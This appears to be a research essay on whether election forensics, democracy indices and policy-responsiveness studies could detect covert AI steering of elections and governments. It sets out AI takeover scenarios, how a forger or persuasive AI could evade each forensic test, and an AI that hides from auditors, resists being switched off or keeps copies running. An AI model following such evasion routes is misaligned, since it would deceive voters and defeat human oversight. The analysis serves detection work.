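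In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) obtained the figure of 0.77 by asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other tasks. Rating democracies may also differ from forecasting.

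But other evidence suggests that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These results weaken Songhori's rationale for averaging four models, which is that independent models rarely share the same errors.

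*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they include. Other choices can make the excess agreement almost disappear. Shared training data therefore needn't explain all the agreement, since some questions are hard for any model. But shared errors don't cancel out in the average, whatever their cause.

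None of these studies measured how much V-Dem's experts rely on AI. Spiro looked for a similar effect among forecasters on the website Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Their forecasts did not clearly shift towards the models' answers. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models because they were much more accurate themselves.

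Shared errors matter especially for covert AI steering, because experts would have little to rely on except their general expectations of a country. In Yang's election task, all four agents expected and found the least fraud in the United States, so asking them about real fraud in a trusted democracy could easily produce four reassuring answers. Asking one model to check another's work is also a weak safeguard. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. If analysts consulted the same system that was doing the steering, agreement among its copies would be worthless as evidence.

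### Sources for human experts to check

In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that a model with web access collect background information, with references, for each country, year and question. V-Dem's experts would verify and rank this information, and would still do the rating themselves. In the pilot, which uses version 16 of the V-Dem data, the model also suggests provisional scores, which the researchers compare with the human experts' scores. The pilot is meant to prepare for an experiment during the coding of version 17.

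Outsiders could then see the facts behind a score. A reference is also easier to check than a model's opinion. But checking catches false statements more easily than omissions. If all five experts receive the same file and it leaves out a local newspaper's report of fraud, all five may miss the fraud even if every item in the file is correct.

V-Dem could reduce this risk by asking experts for a rating both before and after they see the file. It could also give the file to only a randomly chosen half of the experts. If that half agreed with each other more than the rest did, V-Dem would have a reason not to treat the extra agreement as greater certainty.

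## What precinct results would show of AI steering

An AI system could change who wins an election by altering the vote counts or by persuading voters, and neither method has to leave an anomaly in the precinct results. If it altered the counts, the official results would conflict with the paper ballots and any honest copies of the tally sheets. A recount would confirm a result achieved by persuasion, because the votes would be genuine.

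### Altered counts without careless mistakes

Many of the anomalies described in earlier sections, such as the extra zeros in Nigeria and the round percentages in Russia, come from habit or haste. Researchers publish their tests and the patterns they expect from honest results, so a forger who understands both can invent figures that pass the tests. This takes expertise and control over results from the whole country, which local officials working separately don't have. A capable AI system with access to the central tabulation might have both.

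The forger still can't choose the figures freely, because other people may have records of the same votes. Suppose an election has 10,000 precincts with 1,000 registered voters each. Turnout is 60%, every ballot is valid, and candidate A gets 49% of the six million votes. To give A 51%, the forger has to switch 120,000 votes. Suppose also that the opposition has honest copies of the tally sheets from 100 randomly chosen precincts. The table shows the probability that none of these copies contradicts the official results.

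| Precincts altered | Votes switched in each | A's average share there | Chance that all 100 copies match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 51% | None |
| 2,000 | 60 | 59% | About 1 in 5 billion |
| 400 | 300 | 99% | 1.7% |

If the forger spreads the false votes so that each precinct of 600 voters has only twelve, an analyst would see nothing odd, because chance variation is about that large. But every honest copy of a tally sheet would contradict the official figures. If the forger concentrates the false votes in fewer precincts, fewer copies can expose them, but the altered precincts stand out more in statistical tests. Tally sheets and statistical tests therefore work well together, because the sheets are best at exposing fraud that is spread too thinly for the tests to detect.

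The copies help only if people made them before the alteration and kept them out of the forger's reach. If all the parties stored their photographs on one service that the AI system controlled, the copies wouldn't be independent.

The counting machines could also produce false figures, which the tally sheets would then repeat. Only the ballots could expose the error. In this example, a risk-limiting audit with a 5% limit could stop after 299 ballots if they all matched the machines' records. If the machines had misread 2% of the ballots, the chance of finding no error among 299 would be about 0.2%. An AI system that controls only software can't change marks on paper, so it would need people to swap the ballots, as somebody apparently did in Vlasikha. Those people might reveal the fraud. Online votes like Moscow's don't have this protection, and paper ballots provide it only if someone examines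 them.

### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. They rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers collected 76,977 responses on 707 issues.

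The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. They also made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by having a second model choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. People can run such models on their own computers, so investigators could not rely on an AI company having a record of the conversations.

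*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a *Nature* paper by Hause Lin and colleagues published the same year, reports experiments with conversations about real election choices. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a preference scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The team also ran experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts ballot measure. According to one summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

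By 2026, AI models were more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved it 4.6 points more. The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

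### From attitudes to votes

None of these results measures votes. On a scale from 0 to 100, a voter whose preference for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for someone else. The participants in Lin's experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and most experiments paid people to have the conversation.

The best evidence on whether AI persuasion changes behaviour comes from petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not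 supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

This suggests that AI may be better at getting supporters to act than at changing opponents' votes. This is tentative, because signing a petition takes a minute and happens straight after the conversation, while voting takes more effort and may happen weeks later.

Persuasion also works only if people encounter it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. At the end, some of the others had one openly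 persuasive conversation on the subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If about 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in the *Science* experiments, 0.14 standard deviations would remain, which is still four times the covert effect.

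The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among users who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. These users were also slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

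This is reassuring about a company that secretly adds a political instruction to its chatbot, but less so about a more capable system. The researchers deliberately kept their instruction mild and did not change the model's training. However, they also paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so an attempt to change votes in a presidential election might be even less effective.

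People rarely discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Demand probably rises as an election approaches. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with May primaries. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates and that they got voting facts wrong.

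Campaigns can instead contact voters themselves. A growing number did so with AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In that year's Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor used a chatbot to text more than a million voters. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every 100 people contacted. If one conversation in five had changed a vote, as the open conversations about basic income might suggest, Taylor would have gained about 2,000 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so the result can't show whether the texts had any effect.

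In the 10,000-precinct example, 120,000 people would have to change their vote to move A from 49% to 51%. If one conversation in 25 changed a vote, three million people, half of all voters, would need to have such a conversation shortly before election day. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, persuading 120,000 voters would cost $5.8–8.9 million instead of $12 million. The main caveat in the paper is that it is hard to get enough people to talk to a persuasive chatbot.

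Present evidence therefore does not support a covert shift as large as two points. But many elections are decided by less than that, and an AI system could use more than one chatbot.

### Coordinated personas and two campaigns that OpenAI caught

Networks of fake people could get around the shortage of willing listeners. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate the way people behave socially. Such agents could join existing conversations instead of waiting for users to ask about politics. If hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts expressed the same view, it might also seem more popular than it was. The paper is a forecast rather than a measurement, and the researchers write that the swarms' ultimate impact "is not predetermined".

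Known campaigns have so far been less sophisticated. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators used an invented identity to run a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the organisation employed people in Latin America who apparently believed the work was genuine. The operation mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, but some of its work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles.

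OpenAI could investigate because the operators had used its product, in the Russian case mostly to write reports for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts. Digit tests on Bolivian election results could not have revealed a fake research centre. But OpenAI would have had no records if the operators had run an open model on their own computers, and a company can't be the only investigator if its own system might be doing the steering.

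### A two-point shift in 10,000 precincts

Suppose an AI system persuades 120,000 people, spread evenly across the 10,000 precincts. A's share varies from precinct to precinct with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average rises from 49% to 51%, and A wins.

Each forensic method would treat this as an ordinary election:

- **Election fingerprint:** The whole cloud moves up by two points. Turnout is still 60%, and no tail appears.
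- **Klimek's model:** The model takes the most common vote share as the honest one. That share has also risen by two points, so the model finds nothing to explain.
- **Shpilkin's method:** A has 51% at low turnout and 51% at high turnout, so there are no anomalous votes.
- **Eforensics:** The model looks for precincts that differ from others in their area, but all of them have moved together.
- **Last digits:** A's vote count varies by about 90 votes between precincts. Twelve extra votes in each leave the last digits as evenly spread as before.
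- **Whole-number percentages:** Nobody was aiming for a target, so there are no more of them than chance would produce.

The shift doesn't have to be even to go unnoticed. If the AI system persuaded 4% of the other candidate's supporters in every precinct, A would gain 3.2 points where A started with 20%, but only 0.8 points where A started with 80%. The standard deviation of A's precinct vote shares would fall from 15 points to 14.4, which no analyst would find suspicious.

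A comparison with the previous election would clearly show a two-point swing, because with 10,000 precincts the margin of error on the average share is only about 0.3 points. But swings of that size are common, so the swing alone wouldn't be evidence of steering. Honest opinion polls would also show A ahead, because the voters really did change their minds.

Targeted persuasion is easier to see. If the same 120,000 people lived in 2,000 precincts, A would gain ten points in those precincts and nothing elsewhere. The overall standard deviation would rise only to about 15.5 points, but a comparison with the previous election would reveal two separate groups of precincts. An ordinary campaign that concentrated its money and volunteers in the same places would also produce two groups. An analyst could check whether the swing was larger where more people used a particular chatbot. Even if it was,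 heavy users may be younger or better educated than other voters, and might have moved towards A anyway.

The petition experiments suggest that the AI system could instead bring out people who already support A. About 245,000 extra voters would be enough for A to reach 51%. If they all lived in 2,000 precincts, average turnout there would rise from 60% to 72%, and A's share from 49% to almost 58%. Stuffing 122 ballots for A in each precinct would produce the same figures, so Klimek's model and eforensics could indicate fraud. An unfalsified voter list would distinguish this from ballot stuffing, because each extra ballot would have a real voter's signature.

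### Evidence that could reveal persuasion

Platform records are the most direct evidence, because they contain what the AI system told people. Investigators could use them to check whether a chatbot had started to favour one candidate, when that began and how many voters were affected. They would need access that didn't depend on the company's goodwill or on the system under investigation, and they would have to protect users' privacy.

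Outsiders can also ask a chatbot political questions and record the answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so regular audits could detect a change. If a chatbot raised a subject in 3.4% of conversations, as theirs did, a sample of 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of including at least one example. Auditors would still need a comparison, such as an earlier version of the chatbot, to know whether the example was unusual.

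Recent audits show how chatbots could be tested for steering. States United's *AI and Elections* collected 402 answers to voters' questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI in early 2026. Some came from an account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections, which is useful because a chatbot may treat users differently. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) uses a survey of 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 election. It gives language models the voters' views on taxes, immigration and climate change, then compares their advice with the party each person chose. A model that regularly sent people with similar views to the wrong party would be suspect, although people also vote for reasons beyond these three issues.

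The main weakness of audits is that a capable system might recognise the auditor and answer neutrally. Auditors could reduce this risk by collecting real conversations from volunteers. If they use another AI model to judge the answers, that model may have the same leanings, as AI agents did when they analysed election returns.

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, could show whether users of one chatbot had moved towards a candidate while other people had not. Following the same people makes small changes easier to detect. To measure a difference between users and non-users to within two percentage points, separate polls would need about 4,800 people in each group. A panel would need about 1,900 in each group if only one person in ten changed sides between interviews. The panel would not show that the chatbot caused the difference, because people choose which chatbot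 to use.

A randomised comparison removes that problem. A company could randomly assign some users to a version of its chatbot that avoids advice about candidates, then survey both those users and the rest. Ballot secrecy prevents researchers from checking how individuals voted, but they can compare precincts. If a campaign sent AI messages only to voters in a randomly chosen 5,000 of 10,000 precincts, a two-point effect would be clearly detectable, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 points. Precinct results can therefore reveal persuasion if someone chose the target precincts at random before the election.

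## What expert indices would show if elected governments no longer decided

An AI system wouldn't need to influence an election if it could influence whoever won. Officials could count the votes honestly and the winner could take office, while the AI system determined what the government did. Election forensics would find nothing, because the results would be genuine. Expert indices might have a better chance of detecting the influence, since they also cover presidents, parliaments and courts.

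### Where the scenario comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most general version in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so it needn't be hidden or harmful. Bostrom hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His definition depends only on who has the final say, so national elections and parliaments could continue under one.

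*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the state, the economy and culture without a takeover or any single agency behind it. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do more of that work, governments have less reason to listen. The paper argues that current trends and incentives could lead to this outcome without hostile AI or any one transformative advance.

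*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects. One danger it describes is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users but actually serves whoever arranged its training. If a government used such a system for advice, the plotters could influence its decisions without removing anyone from office.

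There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. If progress stalled, or if people fought back once they noticed the loss, the process could stop halfway. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are costly, and that people can remain in control. Politicians also have their own ambitions, and AI systems from competing companies may give them conflicting advice.

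A high democracy score would be another reason for doubt only if the score would fall once a government had lost control.

### Why hidden rulers usually get noticed

Coppedge and colleagues justify V-Dem's election ratings partly on the premise that features favouring the incumbent "are difficult to obscure completely". This usually holds for human rulers because they need so much help. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on other people to fight for them and run the government. Any of these helpers could reveal what they know. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is only 5%. Rulers also have to deal with people who refuse to cooperate, and experts can count the resulting prisoners, exiles and closed newspapers.

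An AI system that governed through advice might need neither helpers who knew what it was doing nor repression. Suppose a president, the ministers and their staff all consult the same system. Each of them knows only that its advice is usually good, so none of them has a secret to leak. If a minister resists a proposal, the system doesn't need to have the minister jailed, because it can offer a better argument or suggest a compromise that leads to the same result a year later.

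Coppedge and colleagues' argument is also about elections, but in this scenario nobody has tampered with one. Journalists and voters pay close attention to who won an election, while far fewer people follow how a government chose between two versions of a banking regulation.

Some visibility remains, because people maintain the data centres where AI systems run. Engineers at the company might be able to read what the system told the president, so they are the potential witnesses. But there may be few of them, and they would have to find a pattern in thousands of answers that each look reasonable. If the engineers are part of a plot, they also have a reason to keep quiet.

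### Questions about who governs

*V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists several questions that might reveal a government without real authority. The last column of the table shows which of them count towards the Electoral or Liberal Democracy Index, according to V-Dem's list of each index's components.

| Subject | Question | Likely answer in this scenario | Counts towards either index |
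|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | "Is the chief executive and legislature appointed through popular elections?" | Yes | Yes |
| Taking office | Did the winners "assume office according to prescribed constitutional rules and norms"? | Yes | No |
| Domestic autonomy | Is the state "autonomous from the control of other states" in its domestic policy? | Yes | No |
| Approval | From which bodies must the head of state "customarily seek approval" before important domestic decisions? | None | No |
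| Constitution | Do members of the executive "respect the constitution"? | Yes | Yes |

The first question covers only how leaders reached office, not what they can do once there. Even sham elections without competition count as popular elections, because other parts of the index measure their quality. Coppedge and colleagues warn that the elected officials index isn't necessarily an important element of democracy in its own right.

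The domestic autonomy question comes closer. Its lowest answer covers countries where local politicians provide legal cover for a foreign power that is really in charge, as in Vichy France. That almost exactly matches the scenario here, except that the question is about control by other states. Experts are also told to ignore restrictions from "international market forces and trans-national corporations". If a foreign company's AI system ran the government, an expert who knew this could still answer that the state was autonomous.

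The options for the approval question include the military, a religious body, a royal council and "other". An expert who suspected an AI system could choose "other" and explain in writing. But a president who follows advice willingly doesn't need anyone's approval, so "none" would be a fair answer. If one expert in five chose "other", V-Dem would publish a value of 0.2 for that option, and outsiders would have to request the written explanation.

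V-Dem also tells experts to answer for the "effective" leader when someone else performs a figurehead's functions, as a regent does for a child monarch. But this rule refers to a person, and V-Dem's staff have already filled in most leaders' names. V-Dem asks experts to rate their confidence in each name and tells them "we do not want you to change the rating". An expert who strongly disagrees can contact V-Dem, but would need good evidence to persuade the staff that software was performing the president's functions.

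Political scientists have long studied elected governments that lack full authority. In 1992 J. Samuel Valenzuela distinguished "tutelary powers", held by unelected bodies that supervise the government as a whole, from "reserved domains", which are policy areas off limits to elected officials. Schedler's idea of tutelage, discussed earlier, belongs to the same tradition. Myanmar's 2008 constitution, for example, reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament and three ministries for the military. In Iran, the unelected Guardian Council can veto laws. Experts could easily find out about both arrangements because they are written into the countries' constitutions. Informal interference by generals is harder to document, but experts can often see signs of it, because generals tend to give warnings and sometimes send tanks.

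One of Freedom House's 25 questions is whether freely elected leaders determine the government's policies. An analyst who knew about the AI system could give the lowest score, but each question is worth at most four points out of 100, so a country with 96 points would fall to 92 and still be rated Free. As in the Electoral Integrity Project's index, the scores are added together, so good scores on other questions can hide a failure that makes those scores almost meaningless.

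### A liberal democracy without a government of its own

Norvia is a hypothetical country where voters directly elect a president, who runs the government, and a single-chamber parliament. The elections are clean, the press is free and the courts are independent. For three years, an AI system has determined nearly every important decision through the advice it gives the president, ministers and members of parliament. Nobody outside the system knows how much influence it has.

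The elected officials score is 1 because voters chose both the president and the parliament. The suffrage score is also 1. If experts' ratings produce scores of 0.95 each for clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression, the Electoral Democracy Index is 0.91.

Suppose the Liberal Component Index averages 0.95 for equality before the law, 0.90 for the courts' power over the executive and 0.94 for parliament's. That makes 0.93. Coppedge and colleagues combine the electoral score (P) and the liberal score (L) as follows:

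liberal democracy = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The exponent reduces the contribution of a weak electoral score. Norvia gets 0.85, which would put it among the world's best-rated countries. If it also scores well on law enforcement and access to justice, it meets every condition for a liberal democracy.

The experts answered each of these questions correctly, because the elections were free and fair and journalists can criticise the president. Norvia's problem is different from the error experts share when they all overlook fraud. Learning the facts would correct that error, but most of Norvia's ratings would still be correct even if the experts knew the facts.

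Better-informed experts might lower a few scores. V-Dem rates whether parliament questions officials, investigates the executive and exercises oversight. An expert might decide that members who rely on the president's adviser can't do this properly. But the parliamentary score would have to fall from 0.94 to 0.55 before the Liberal Component Index dropped to 0.8, the threshold for a liberal democracy. The parliamentary score might not fall at all, because an AI system could help members ask more questions and publish longer reports.

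A country's score on V-Dem's Deliberative Democracy Index could even rise. The index measures, among other things, whether politicians give reasoned justifications for their decisions and respect counterarguments. An AI system that drafted the president's speeches would probably do both well.

The figurehead rule could make Norvia a closed autocracy, like a country where an unelected king controls the cabinet. If V-Dem's staff decided that the AI system was the effective head of state, the country's chief executive would be unelected. The elected officials score would fall from 1 to 0, and the Electoral Democracy Index from 0.91 to 0.42. The formula does not represent the more likely situation, in which an AI system decides some things, influences others and leaves the rest to the president.

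### Whether policy follows public opinion

Another approach is to check whether citizens get what they want, regardless of who makes the decisions. V-Dem's scheme includes a majoritarian principle, under which a majority must be able to "implement their will in terms of policy", but Coppedge and colleagues say this has "proven impossible for us to operationalize and measure fully". V-Dem instead publishes an index of whether different parties control different parts of government, and that index wouldn't show anything unusual in Norvia.

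Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page attempted such a measurement for the United States in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated how much the outcome depended on the preferences of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale, and organised interest groups. Affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence, but the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference once the model accounted for the other two groups.

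Critics dispute how much this matters in practice. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so the two groups may have done equally well. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that policy would look much the same whichever group politicians followed, because the two usually want similar things. Omar Bashir objected that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens.

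Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get the policies they want, but call this "democracy by coincidence" if it happens only because more powerful people want the same policies. Likewise, if the AI system's goals in Norvia mostly match public opinion, policy will follow opinion closely even though the public has no influence. In the United States, Gilens and Page could separate the public's influence from that of affluent people and interest groups because they had data on what those groups wanted, but no survey records the goals of a covert AI system.

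The system could also choose when to interfere. If it followed public opinion on 95 of every 100 issues and overrode it on the five that mattered most to its goals, Norvia would look very responsive.

If the system can also change public opinion, the measure becomes even less informative. Suppose it chooses a side on each issue regardless of what people want, and initial support for its side is spread evenly between 20% and 80%. A majority will agree with it on half of the issues. If it then raises support for its side by ten percentage points on every issue, a majority will agree with it on about two-thirds. Policy appears more responsive only because opinion has moved towards it.

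Ten points is close to the average effect of one persuasive conversation in the *Science* experiments, but that effect faded and participants had agreed to talk. Nobody has shown that a covert system could shift a whole country's opinion that much. But even a smaller shift would distort the measure, and polling people before the government acts wouldn't help if the persuasion had already begun. Gilens and Page acknowledge that their data don't capture elites' power to shape what the public wants.

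Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing policy with opinions recorded before officials and voters started using the system. But people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a war or a recession, so the older the opinions are, the harder it is to attribute a mismatch to steering.

### Signs that might remain

**Unexplained reliance on one adviser.** If ministers accept 95% of an AI system's recommendations, they may have stopped using their own judgement, or the recommendations may be good. How ministers explain their decisions could help distinguish the two. A minister who has thought about a decision should be able to say which alternatives the government rejected and what would change the decision. If ministers, their officials and parliament's own advisers all give the same explanation, investigators should check whether it came from the same system.

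This requires records of what officials asked and what the system replied. Such records can become public, as in 2025, when the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. Investigators could also test reliance by giving officials invented cases to decide, some with sound advice and some with deliberately bad advice. Officials who approve the bad advice about as often as the good are probably not checking it.

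Parties that campaigned on opposite programmes should make some different decisions once in office. If several such governments make the same unexpected choices after adopting the same AI system, the system may be influencing all of them. But governments also copy each other, hire the same consultants and face the same problems, so agreement on a sensible policy is weak evidence of AI influence.

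Matches in arbitrary details are more informative. Suppose two governments each have to choose a date, a fee or a threshold in 20 new laws, with five equally good options each time. If they chose independently, they would match about four times on average, and would match ten or more times in only about 0.3% of cases. That many matches would suggest a common source, but wouldn't show whether the AI system had a goal or was simply giving everyone its standard answer.

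The comparison also requires governments that don't use the system. If every country adopted it, as might happen under a singleton, nobody would know what independent decisions looked like.

**Failed attempts to reverse course.** Robert Dahl, whose account of democracy V-Dem's electoral index follows, defined power in 1957 as the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. By this definition, hidden power becomes visible mainly when somebody resists it. If a new president promises to end a policy but then continues it after a few briefings, that could be evidence of outside control. Four presidents in a row doing the same would be stronger evidence, although they may all have discovered that the policy was better than they thought.

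Trying to switch the AI system off would be the most direct test. Suspicious signs would include officials losing the authority to switch it off, ministries never carrying out orders, and copies continuing to run elsewhere. Ordinary dependence can look similar at first. For example, governments struggle to replace old tax software, which has no political goals, because nobody remembers how it works.

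A government could distinguish between some of these explanations by randomly choosing half of its departments to work without the system for three months, using human advisers or an unrelated AI system instead, and comparing their decisions with those of the other departments. If the departments without the system were only slower, the government would learn how much it depended on the system. If they also chose different policies, it could examine which goals the system's advice had favoured. The trial could still miss steering if the system could detect that its removal was temporary and avoided controversial advice until the three months ended.
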